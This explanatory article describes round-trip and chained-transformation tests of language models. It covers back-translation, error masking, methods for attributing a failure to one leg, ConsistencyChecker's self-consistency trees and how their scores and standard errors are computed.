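# Round-trip and chained-transformation tests of language model reliability

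## What is a round-trip test, and why use one?

A round-trip test evaluates a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, machine translation and coding assistants. The tester has the model transform a text or a program and then undo the transformation. If the model did both steps well, the final text should mean the same as the original, or the final program should do the same thing when it runs. The tester compares the result with the original, so no one has to prepare a correct answer in advance. This is called reference-free evaluation. Researchers have used round trips to test translation, programming and the editing of working documents. Some tests repeat the round trip many times, because small errors can accumulate.

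Translation is the easiest example to picture. A model asked to translate "The committee postponed the vote until Thursday because two members were ill" into French might write "Le comité a reporté le vote à jeudi parce que deux membres étaient malades." Given only the French and asked for English, it might return "The committee put off the vote until Thursday because two members were sick." A few words have changed but no information is lost, so this deserves a high score. If the vote were cancelled or moved to Tuesday in the returned English, a reader who knows no French could still see that something went wrong in one of the two translations.

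Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, give an equally small example with code. The original function multiplies two positive whole numbers. The model first has to rewrite it so that it adds in a loop, and then has to turn the loop back into plain multiplication. In Python, the original and a correct rewrite could look like this:

```
def product(a, b):
    return a * b

def product(a, b):
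    total = 0
    for _ in range(b):
        total += a
    return total
```

The tester runs the original function and the restored one on the same inputs, say 3 and 4, and checks that both return 12. Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs are functionally equivalent, even if their code is different. The original function supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to work it out beforehand.

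In symbols, both examples have the same form:

x → y = f(x) → x̂ = g(y)

Here x is the original and f is the forward leg, which produces the intermediate y (the French sentence, or the loop). The backward leg g turns y into a reconstruction, x̂. A similarity function, sim(x, x̂), scores how closely x and x̂ agree in meaning or behaviour, usually from 0 to 1. Choosing that function is hard. In most tests, f and g are the same model given different instructions.

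A model can produce different output each time it runs, so a single trip is a noisy measurement. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, deal with this by averaging. They draw N_f intermediates from the original and N_b reconstructions from each intermediate, and compute

score(x) = (1 / (N_f × N_b)) × Σ sim(x, x̂)

where the sum runs over all the reconstructions. By default they set N_f to 3 and N_b to 1: the model describes a piece of code in English three times, and then writes code once from each description.

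The model must not be able to see the original during the backward leg, or it could simply copy it from the conversation. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, therefore run every leg as a separate session. In one of their tasks, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then, in a new session, merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. Laban et al. also exclude edits that only add material, since the model could undo them just by deleting the addition.

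A round-trip test can use a single number as its input. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 models convert a percentage into a verbal expression of probability and then convert the expression back into a percentage. Raw scores on this test can be misleading. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always writes "equally likely" and always converts it back to 50 will be off by 25 points on average. That is better than the 33.3 points expected from random guessing, even though the phrase carries no information about the input. Four of the 19 models did no better than 25 points.

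### The case for doing without reference answers

Researchers usually test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with answers that people have written or checked. Benchmarks for code require paying skilled programmers and tend to be narrow. Allamanis and colleagues point out that two standard ones, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of introductory, self-contained exercises, while two others, ARCADE and DS-1000, cover simple data science with a handful of popular libraries. Most working programmers spend their time on other kinds of tasks. Using round trips, the same researchers could sample code from 77 open-source Python projects and ask models to describe and rewrite each sample. Nobody had to write the descriptions by hand, and rerunning the projects' existing automated tests showed whether the rewritten code still worked.

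"Reference-free" tests still require human work. In that example, somebody had already written the tests for another purpose. Laban and colleagues had no such tests for recipes or ledgers, so they built a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The effort is still worthwhile, because one scoring program works for every document of its kind, whereas a reference answer works for only one question.

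In translation, the shortage is of human reference translations. The usual scores compare a model's output with a human translation of the same text, but Hong and colleagues note that these are often unavailable for smaller languages and specialised subjects. A round trip needs only the source text. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent each of 200 English texts through eight different sequences of languages and back, which gave them 1,600 test items without reference translations.

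Another problem is leakage. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a benchmark that has been public for a while may well be in the training data, answers included. A high score might then reflect memory. Skorobogat and colleagues raise this worry about FLORES and WMT, two established translation benchmarks that draw on Wikipedia and other sources common in training data. Outsiders can seldom check, because developers rarely disclose what they trained a model on. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by having one model write new paragraphs and new programming problems for the others to transform. New material matters even though a round trip has no answer key to leak, because a model that had memorized a famous passage could still restore it from a bad translation.

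The last advantage is that a human or machine judge can work entirely in the source language. Since x and x̂ are both in that language, the judge can, for example, compare two English paragraphs without looking at the Korean or Swahili in between. Skorobogat and colleagues emphasize this advantage for the strongest models. Ideally, a judge grading their translations directly would know the target language better than those models do, but no such model exists.

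Comparing in the source language may make judging more accurate, and *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this effect. It tests whether a formal specification, which states what a program must guarantee in a language that a machine can check, matches what its author asked for in English. The specification already exists, so the method uses only a backward leg: one model translates it into English without seeing the author's request, and a second model compares the two English texts. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but because of one wrong index, the specification removed the last. A judge looking at the formal text could easily miss that error, but the blind translation described a result with "all elements except the last one", which made the mismatch obvious.

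Across four formal languages, a judge that saw only the two English texts scored 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points higher than one that also saw the specification. (The score averages the share of sound specifications that the judge accepted and the share of faulty ones that it caught.) The judge that saw the specification did worse mostly because it rejected more sound specifications. But the benefit of translating back depends on the judge. When Amster and colleagues tested four judges that could all see the specification, adding the English back-translation raised the weakest judge's score by up to 27 points and didn't improve the strongest judge's. A judge that reads the intermediate language fluently may not need the translation. No such judge is available for a language that even the best models handle poorly, so the argument for comparing in English still holds there.

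### Where the idea comes from

Long before language models, researchers who ran surveys abroad had the same problem because they could not read the translations they had paid for. The classic treatment is Brislin's (1970) *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, in which 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays on three subjects at two levels of difficulty. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes the procedure in detail. One bilingual translates the questionnaire, a second who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researcher compares the two versions in the source language. Brislin wrote only that identical versions "suggest" an equivalent translation.

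Brislin did not claim to have invented the technique. Coulthard describes an earlier survey in Laos, which Fink published in 1963. Fink could not find anyone competent to translate from English into Lao, so the questionnaire went from English to Thai to Lao, then back through Thai to English. Some of the results differed significantly from the original, so Fink revised the English and checked the versions in between. Fink used this chain of transformations to repair the questionnaire. Brislin saw that the errors also give the researcher some idea of how competent the translators are, and this second use is the one that matters for language models.

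The method became close to standard for health questionnaires. Coulthard, a translator, thinks people should stop using it. One complaint is that it lets people control a translation they cannot read. This is a large part of its appeal to people who test language models.

The other source is software testing. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a tool tries to break the rule with many random inputs. The approach goes back to QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that Claessen and Hughes presented in 2000. One popular rule is that compressing a file and then decompressing it must give back the same file. Allamanis and colleagues name this as their inspiration.

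The Hypothesis article *The Encode/Decode invariant*, about a Python tool of the same kind, shows such a rule catching a bug. The program under test shortens text by storing each character with the number of times it repeats, so "110" becomes two 1s and one 0. Without the line that resets the counter, the program stores two 1s and two 0s, which decode to "1100". The tool finds this failing case by itself, without anyone having to specify the correct encoding for any input.

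Programmers like these rules because they are short. *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, by Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, reports interviews with developers at the trading firm Jane Street, and round trips came up in 11 of the 30 interviews. *Property-based testing in Python*, by de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), classified a random sample of 367 property-based tests from public projects and found that 51 of them, about 14%, were round trips.

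Round-trip tests are less exact for language models than for software. Decompression has to return exactly the same file, so a single failure proves that there is a bug. Nobody expects a translator to return exactly the same sentence, so tests for language models need a similarity function and an average over many round trips.

### The other "self-consistency"

Hong and colleagues arrange their round trips in what they call self-consistency trees, but "self-consistency" already had a different, well-known meaning in the field. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the word for a voting procedure in which a model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its reasoning, and the most common final answer is kept. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 40 samples per question raised the accuracy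 of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses "self-consistency" for majority voting. It also explains that voting can work even for a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time, because the right answer still gets the most votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

Voting is used to get better answers from a model, while a round trip is used to grade one. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Forty translations of a long paragraph would probably all differ, so none would win. And because a vote compares a model's answers only with each other, it can't catch an error the model makes every time, such as misreading a French idiom the same way in all 40 answers. A round trip compares the result with something the model did not produce in that session, so it may expose the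 mistake. Hong and colleagues add that repeated answers to one prompt cannot show how meaning drifts when each step's output becomes the next step's input.

To check whether a round-trip score measures anything useful, researchers usually score a group of models and compare the scores with a measure they already trust, such as human ratings. They report the agreement as a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line, with one score falling as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). Spearman's ρ is the same calculation done on the models' ranks, so only their order counts. With six models, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings lowers ρ from 1 to 0.94.

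## What follows when a round trip fails or succeeds?

A failed round trip proves more than a successful one. Suppose the operation is reversible, meaning that a correct intermediate holds everything needed to rebuild the original, and the similarity function is sound, meaning that it never marks down a reconstruction that agrees with the original. Then two correct legs will always pass, so a failure means at least one leg went wrong.

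A round trip can pass even when one leg is wrong. In the committee example, the model might have ended its French sentence with "parce que deux membre était malade". Despite the three grammatical errors, a competent translator would still return "because two members were ill", and the test would record a perfect score. This is error masking, in which the backward leg turns a wrong intermediate back into something close to the original.

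Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply similar logic to models that nobody can grade. Their main example is chess. Programs play so much better than people that no person can say whether a program has judged a position correctly. A person can still check rules of this form:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

When inputs are related in a known way, the right answers must sometimes be related too. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. For example, rotating a chessboard makes no difference to who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and had the program Leela Chess Zero evaluate each one in several orientations. In 0.6% of them, its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss)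 to 1 (a win), so at least one evaluation of each of those positions was wrong. Passing the test doesn't show that the evaluations are right, because a program that called every position a draw would also pass.

Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules without exceptions, because they preferred missing some bugs to reporting false ones. Testers can't be as strict with ordinary language, where similarity functions make mistakes and some operations are not fully reversible. In a round trip, the model also writes the input for the second step. A bad French translation changes what the model has to translate back, so one error can cancel another.

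### A hundred round trips

Suppose a tester runs 100 round trips from English to measure how well a model translates into French. The forward leg damages 10 texts. The backward leg repairs 4 of those 10 by guessing what the French should have been, and it damages 5 of the 90 texts that the forward leg left intact.

| | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French is right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
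| French is wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The tester sees only the bottom row. Of the 11 failures, 5 are not forward errors, and 4 of the 89 passes contain bad French. The failure rate of 11% is close to the true forward error rate of 10% only because these two kinds of mistake nearly cancel.

In general,

failure rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)b

where e is the share of intermediates that are wrong, m is the share of wrong intermediates that the backward leg masks, and b is the share of correct intermediates that it damages. In the example, e is 0.10, m is 0.40 and b is 5/90. Now suppose the model gets better at writing French and damages only 2 texts in 100, while m and b stay the same. The test would report between 6 and 7 failures, and more than 80% of them would come from the backward leg. The better the forward leg becomes, the less a failure tells the tester about it.

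Real tests are less clear-cut, because they rank outputs by how much was lost. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 3,000 English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. A system translated each one back into Pali, and the researchers compared the wording with the original. The 20% that looked worst contained 67.1% of the errors that a panel had judged to be major, far more than a random fifth would be expected to contain. Still, only 23.2% of the flagged translations contained a major error. The sample was also deliberately rich in risky passages, which makes the errors easier to find. A risk score that didn't use back-translation caught 71.0% of the major errors, and adding back-translation raised this only to 72.5%.

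Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, assume that masking is rare. Their method has a model answer the same questions about the original and the back-translation, then compares the answers. They argue that a good translation system is unlikely to hide an error when translating back, and that at worst it will add errors and make the test too cautious.

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Oksanen planted errors in published translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, such as a wrong number, a missing "not", or "should" in place of "must". A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the passages back into English, and an error counted as caught only if it was still visible in the English. Excluding one type of error that the automatic scoring handled badly, the back-translations showed 87% of the planted errors, but only 67% after the model was trained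 further on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

The weakened obligations account for much of the drop. Before the extra training, the model's back-translations hid 3% of them, and afterwards they hid 62%. In one case, the Estonian text had been altered to mean that used oil "should" be collected, and the trained model wrote that it "must" be. In 40% of the training pairs whose English side contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation would not have contained one, often because the other language used a plain imperative. From these pairs, the model learned to write "must" where such manuals usually have it, even when the source text did not call for it.

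The extra training raised COMET, a standard automatic score of translation quality, from 80.0 to 84.9 on unaltered text, so a tester who chose the model for the backward leg by COMET score would have chosen the worse error detector. Oksanen studied one small model and one manufacturer, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But any model strongly biased toward what a text would normally say could mask errors in the same way.

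### Which leg failed?

A tester who reads both languages can see where the error came in by reading the intermediate text, but anyone else needs other evidence.

An early attempt used other translation systems as witnesses. Cao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SemMT*, sent 500 English sentences into Chinese and back with Google Translate, and found by hand that 265 had come back wrong. They set aside 148 of these, in which only the singular or plural had changed. Of the remaining 117, the forward leg was at fault in 87 and the backward leg in 30. (If both legs had erred, they blamed the forward leg.)

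To assign the fault automatically, Cao and colleagues had Microsoft's Bing and the Chinese service Youdao translate the same texts. They measured how closely Google's output agreed with the other two systems in each direction, and compared this with the usual agreement for correct translations. They attributed the error to the leg whose agreement had fallen further below its usual level. With the best of four similarity measures, this was right for 74 of the 87 forward errors and 15 of the 30 backward errors, or 76% overall. The method was therefore no better than chance on backward errors, and always blaming the forward leg would have been right 74% of the time.

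A newer approach uses a language model to find the faulty step. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model translate Texas traffic and wildlife rules into formal logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A program called a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model reads the original rule and all three translations, identifies the earliest step that changed the meaning, and explains the error. The translating model then repairs that step.

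When GPT-5.2 diagnosed the failures, it attributed them to the initial translation into logic 83% of the time for traffic rules and 97% of the time for wildlife rules. Most of this came from the prompt's instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first problem. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction and repeated the first round of diagnoses, the share fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. The diagnoses are hard to trust because they depend so much on the prompt's wording.

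Using Claude Opus 4.6 to name the faulty step, with GPT-5.2 still doing everything else, raised the number of traffic rules that ended with two equivalent versions from 124 to 136 out of 150, and the number of wildlife rules from 60 to 72 out of 76. This suggests that Claude's diagnoses were more useful, but success here means passing the round trip, and a repair can produce a pass without making the formal rule faithful.

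Repeated sampling can suggest which leg of a failed round trip caused the error. If a tester runs the backward leg several times on one intermediate and some of the reconstructions are correct, the intermediate probably contained the necessary information. If every reconstruction loses the same detail, the forward leg is more likely at fault, although a backward leg that consistently makes the same mistake would produce the same pattern. A tester can also use one fixed backward translator for every model under test, so that differences in their scores come from their forward legs. Many tests don't do this. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has each model translate in both directions and acknowledges that it cannot tell which direction a problem came from.

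### When both legs share a mistake

Using one model for both legs also makes masking more likely. Suppose a model treats the French word "actuellement", which means "currently", as the equivalent of "actually". It translates "Actually, the vote is on Thursday" as "Actuellement, le vote est jeudi", and then translates that back as "Actually, the vote is on Thursday." The reconstruction is perfect even though the French is wrong, because the backward leg repeats the mistake in reverse rather than repairing it. Running the legs in separate sessions doesn't help, because the model makes the same error in both.

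A different model doing the reverse translation may not make the same error, and would then expose it. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) translated 10,000 sentences between Italian and a variant of Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, and got worse round-trip results when a different model did the reverse translation. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but a model may also be better at translating text in its own style. The models had also been trained on these sentences, which raised the scores.

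Amrollahi and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own test. If a model drops a condition from a traffic rule when it first writes the logic, the condition will also be missing from the English made from that logic and from the second logical version. The solver then finds the two logical versions equivalent, even though both are wrong. As a partial check, they had a separate, smaller model compare the original rule with the English reconstruction. Across all their experiments, it judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 16.2% of the rules that passed and 28.7% of those that failed. The smaller model makes its own mistakes on legal text, so these figures are not error rates, but the gap suggests that a pass is real but modest evidence of faithfulness.

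In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found signs that, in medicine, a model that agrees with itself more often can be less reliable. In their tests, a model writes something that is supposed to have a certain property. In a separate prompt, the same model then judges whether it has that property or answers a question that depends on it. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve the new question. These tests are not round trips, but they also need no answer key.

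Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 such tests on 10 models, covering 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so they rescaled the agreement rates:

adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

An agreement score of 0 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as real errors. Models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. In their fitted statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect agreement roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

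The association between self-agreement and mistakes rests on only ten models and is only moderately significant after accounting for the small sample (p = 0.036). Within any one model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The association also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluates it. The association may arise because some models tend to approve whatever they read, so they often agree with themselves and also miss mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. Their result is a good reason not to treat agreement as a substitute for accuracy, though it does not show that consistency causes errors.

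### Distinctions the intermediate cannot carry

A correct intermediate often lacks some of the information in the original, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural, so "the dog" and "the dogs" can have the same correct translation. A translator working backward then has to guess, and even a perfect one will sometimes guess wrong. This happened in the 148 sentences that Cao and colleagues set aside, more than half of all those that came back wrong. They list such cases among the causes of false alarms.

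If the forward leg correctly turns two different originals into the same intermediate, the intermediate is lossy, and no backward leg can reliably recover both originals. In that case, a failed round trip doesn't prove that either leg made an error, and the tester needs to know how much loss was unavoidable.

The test that turns percentages into words and back makes it possible to put a number on this. "Fairly unlikely" is a reasonable description of 30%, but it is also a reasonable description of 27%, and nothing in the phrase says which was meant. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* calculates the smallest average error possible for a model that has only k different answers to give. The best it can do is divide the range from 0 to 100 into k equal bins and always answer with the midpoint of the right bin. Each bin is 100/k wide. Inputs within a bin lie between 0 and half its width from the midpoint,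 so on average they are a quarter of its width away:

floor(k) = (100/k) / 4 = 25/k

The lowest possible average error is 6.25 points with four possible answers and 25 points with one. The 25-point error is the constant baseline, which is the error of a model that always answers 50.

The researchers gave each model 30 numbers and ran the full round trip five times on each number. They took k to be the number of different percentages the model returned. The last column shows how far each model's average error was above its floor.

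| Model | k | Floor | Average error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 2.82 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 | 3.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.32 | 5.19 | 3.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 | 3.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 4.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.79 | 6.74 | 4.95 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 | 5.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.92 | 7.15 | 5.23 |
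| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 | 6.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.09 | 8.27 | 7.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 | 7.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.08 | 12.81 | 10.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 13.23 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 19.44 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 23.19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 24.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 23.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 25.63 |

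GPT-5.5 has the lowest error, but GPT-5.4 comes closest to the minimum error possible with the number of different answers it used. It used only nine, and more than half of its error would be unavoidable for any model limited to nine answers. For the models at the bottom of the table, having few different answers explains very little of the error.

The floor is flawed because a model that returns different percentages for the same word will have a higher k, and therefore a lower floor, than a consistent model with the same vocabulary. Gemma 4 8B may be an example. It has one of the highest values of k in the table, and its choice of words also varied the most when it was given the same number again.

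At least two of the four models with errors above 25 preserved some information about the number through the round trip, even though their errors were worse than the constant baseline. The researchers shuffled each model's answers among its inputs 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. This almost never happened for Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano. For Mistral-7B it happened in about 10% of the shuffles, so its answers may have had nothing to do with the inputs.

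A low error on this test doesn't mean that people would understand the words as the model intended. When the researchers asked the 19 models directly what "possible" means as a percentage, the average answer was about 51, compared with about 37 in earlier studies of people. A model that wrote "possible" for 51% and then read it back as 51% would get a perfect score, but many of its readers would take the word to mean a much lower number.

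## How does a tree of transformations work?

A single round trip measures what a model loses in two steps. People often put a document or a program through many more steps, and small losses may add up or cancel out. Hong and colleagues' method, ConsistencyChecker, therefore makes further round trips from the results of earlier ones. It tries several kinds of round trip at every stage, so the results branch out from the original to form what is called the self-consistency tree.

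The method uses two models. The evaluator writes the original texts or programs and the instructions for transforming them. The evaluatee, the model under test, carries out all the transformations. In the main experiments, the evaluator was Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. It wrote ten originals for translation and ten for programming, and every evaluatee worked from the same ones.

### Building the tree

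The smallest part of the method is an operation. The operation is the forward leg of a round trip, and its inverse is the backward leg. The model performs the operation when given a prompt p and the inverse when given a second prompt, p_inverse.

A node is a pair, v = (c, I), where c is the content and I is a list of test inputs. For a function that multiplies two numbers, c is the code, and I might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (7, 9). The root node is the original. An edge connects a node to the result of one full round trip. The new node keeps the same test inputs, so the tester can run both programs on the same numbers. The intermediate, such as the French text, has no node.

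The algorithm grows the tree one level at a time. In simplified Python, it looks like this:

```
level = [root]
for depth in range(max_depth):
    next_level = []
    for node in level:
        for p, p_inverse in operation_pairs:
            intermediate = model(p, node.content)
            restored = model(p_inverse, intermediate)
            child = Node(restored, node.inputs)
            tree.add_edge(node, child)
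            next_level.append(child)
    level = next_level
```

For translation, the three operation pairs are usually round trips through French, German and Spanish. The root has three children, each child has three of its own, and so on. At the depth of three that Hong and colleagues used, this gives 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 new nodes. Each new node requires two calls to the model, so one tree requires 78 calls and ten trees require 780. A fourth level would raise the total for one tree to 240 calls, and a fifth to 726.

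### Text as a program with no inputs

Translation and programming seem to need different tests, since a tester can run a program but not a paragraph. Hong and colleagues get around this by putting the paragraph inside a program. They ask the evaluator for a complicated 400-word news paragraph, written as a function that returns the text:

```
def main():
    return "In the ever-evolving landscape of ..."
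```

This function takes no inputs, so I is empty, and running it produces the paragraph. For programming, the evaluator writes a very hard problem in the style of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, along with a solution and 20 test inputs. In the operations, the evaluatee rewrites the solution in a different but equivalent way and then changes it back.

The tester can now treat both tasks alike. To compare two nodes, the tester runs each one on the shared inputs, with a limit of two seconds per input, and scores how similar the outputs are:

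sim(v_i, v_j) = similarity of exec(c_i, I) and exec(c_j, I)

Here exec means running the program and collecting its outputs. Even a wrong solution can serve as a root, because the comparison only measures whether later versions behave like it. The same design could cover other tasks that can be expressed in Python. Hong and colleagues suggest step-by-step arithmetic but did not test it.

The drawback is that a programming error can look like a translation error. In one published tree, a round trip on a full paragraph returned only the word "None", with a similarity to the root of 0.05. Python gives "None" when a function returns nothing, so the fault may well have been in the code around the paragraph, which someone who only wanted a translation would not have needed.

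### Scoring paths, trees and forests

A path is a sequence of nodes in which each is the child of the one before. Its length is the number of round trips it contains. The consistency score of a path compares only its two ends:

C(P) = sim(first node, last node)

For a whole tree T, the score C_n is the average over the set P_n(T) of all paths of length n:

C_n(T) = (1 / |P_n(T)|) × Σ C(P)

A forest F is a set of M trees grown from different roots, and its score is the average of theirs:

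C_n(F) = (1 / M) × Σ C_n(T_m)

The paper contains a slip in the definition of P_n(T). It writes a path of n steps as (v₁, …, v_n) and requires an edge from v_i to v_(i+1) for every i from 1 to n. But n nodes have only n − 1 edges between them, and the last of these conditions refers to a node, v_(n+1), that isn't in the list. If a path of length 1 really had one node, the tester would compare that node with itself and C₁ would always be perfect. Elsewhere, Hong and colleagues define length as the number of operation pairs, so a path of length n must have n + 1 nodes:

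P_n(T) = {(v₀, …, v_n) : (v_(i−1), v_i) is an edge for i = 1, …, n}

Under this definition, a path can start at any node that has enough levels below it. A tree with three operation pairs and a depth of three has 39 paths of length 1, one for each edge. It has 36 paths of length 2: 9 start at the root and 27 start one level down. All 27 paths of length 3 run from the root to a leaf (a node on the last level).

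Hong and colleagues use C₃ of the forest as their main result. They reason that a larger n takes more computation, while a smaller one misses errors that build up over several steps. This supports a moderate n, but not three in particular. They say in an appendix that they chose the size of the trees after preliminary experiments. They report no scores for longer paths.

### What a tree adds to a single chain

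A tester could also make three round trips in a row without branching. Hong and colleagues sometimes used such chains. For part of their comparison with the translation benchmark WMT 2024, each "tree" had one branch and a height of 12 because only one other language was involved.

With three languages, there are 27 possible sequences of three round trips, and a single chain covers one of them. Running all 27 as separate chains would take 81 round trips, but a tree takes 39 because sequences that begin the same way share their early steps. The tree also lets the tester compare branches and find the step where meaning was lost.

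The paper's example is a paragraph of about 290 tokens (words or pieces of words) on how the policies of the European Central Bank affect world markets. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, translated it into French and back and returned one sentence of about 40 tokens. The sentence was based mainly on the last sentence of the original and didn't mention the bank. Its similarity to the root was 0.33, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The 12 nodes below it all scored between 0.24 and 0.29, since no later translation could recover the lost content.

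The first round trips through German and Spanish both scored 0.95. Hong and colleagues write that these two branches stayed above 0.86, which is nearly right, but in their published full tree, two leaves of the German branch scored just under 0.86 and a third was the "None" already mentioned.

A tester who ran only a chain beginning with French might have concluded that the model can't translate, while one who began with Spanish would probably have noticed nothing unusual. The full tree gives a better diagnosis because it also includes French round trips in the other two branches. Seven of the nine French round trips from a full-length paragraph returned a full-length paragraph, as did all 18 of the German and Spanish ones. The other two French round trips returned the 40-token sentence and the "None". This might point to a weakness in French, but if two failures fell at random among the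 27 round trips, both would be French about one time in ten.

The tree also shows whether the order of the languages matters. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B worked from the same paragraph, and six of its leaves had passed through each language once:

| Order of the round trips | Similarity to the root |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, French | 0.974 |
| French, Spanish, German | 0.970 |
| German, French, Spanish | 0.968 |
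| Spanish, German, French | 0.966 |
| French, German, Spanish | 0.938 |
| Spanish, French, German | 0.936 |

The model ran through each order only once, with some randomness in its output, so differences between single leaves may be due to chance. Averages over all 27 leaves are more informative. The nine leaves whose last round trip was through German averaged 0.941, compared with 0.965 for French and 0.964 for Spanish. The first language made almost no difference, with averages of 0.955 for French, 0.956 for German and 0.959 for Spanish. In this tree, at least, a round trip through German lowered the score, and later round trips through other languages mostly raised it again.

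### Why 27 leaves are not 27 independent observations

Sharing early steps reduces the number of round trips needed, but it also lets one failure affect many paths. The failed French round trip lowered the scores of nine leaves. Those nine averaged 0.27, while the German branch averaged 0.80 and the Spanish branch 0.91, so C₃ for the whole tree was 0.66. If the French branch had done as well as the other two, C₃ would have been about 0.86. In a forest of ten trees, that one failure among 390 round trips would lower the final score by about two points out of 100.

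How much a failure counts depends on when it happens. Suppose one round trip destroys the text, all the others are perfect, and nothing repairs the damage. The table gives the share of paths that include the failed round trip.

| Stage of the failure | Paths of length 1 | Paths of length 2 | Paths of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round trip | 1 of 39 (3%) | 3 of 36 (8%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Second round trip | 1 of 39 (3%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
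| Third round trip | 1 of 39 (3%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

If the destroyed text scores 0, a model that fails once, at the first stage, and makes no later mistakes gets a C₁ of 0.97 and a C₃ of 0.67. Hong and colleagues interpret a high C₁ with a low C₃ as a sign that a model gets worse over longer sequences. To distinguish that from a single early failure, a tester has to look at the individual branches.

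The shared steps also affect how precise a score is. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which estimates how far an average would typically move if the tester repeated the experiment with new material. The simple formula assumes independent observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction for test questions that come in related groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage:

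SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_(i,c) − s̄)(s_(j,c) − s̄) )

Here SE is the simple standard error, N is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and s_(i,c) is score i in cluster c. The sum is large when scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. If the scores within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as only one observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one.

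The formula raises the standard error for the 27 leaves of the Qwen-2.5-7B tree from 0.06 to 0.16 when the three main branches are treated as clusters. About four independent leaves would give the same precision. Three clusters are too few for a reliable estimate, so the 0.16 only illustrates the size of the problem.

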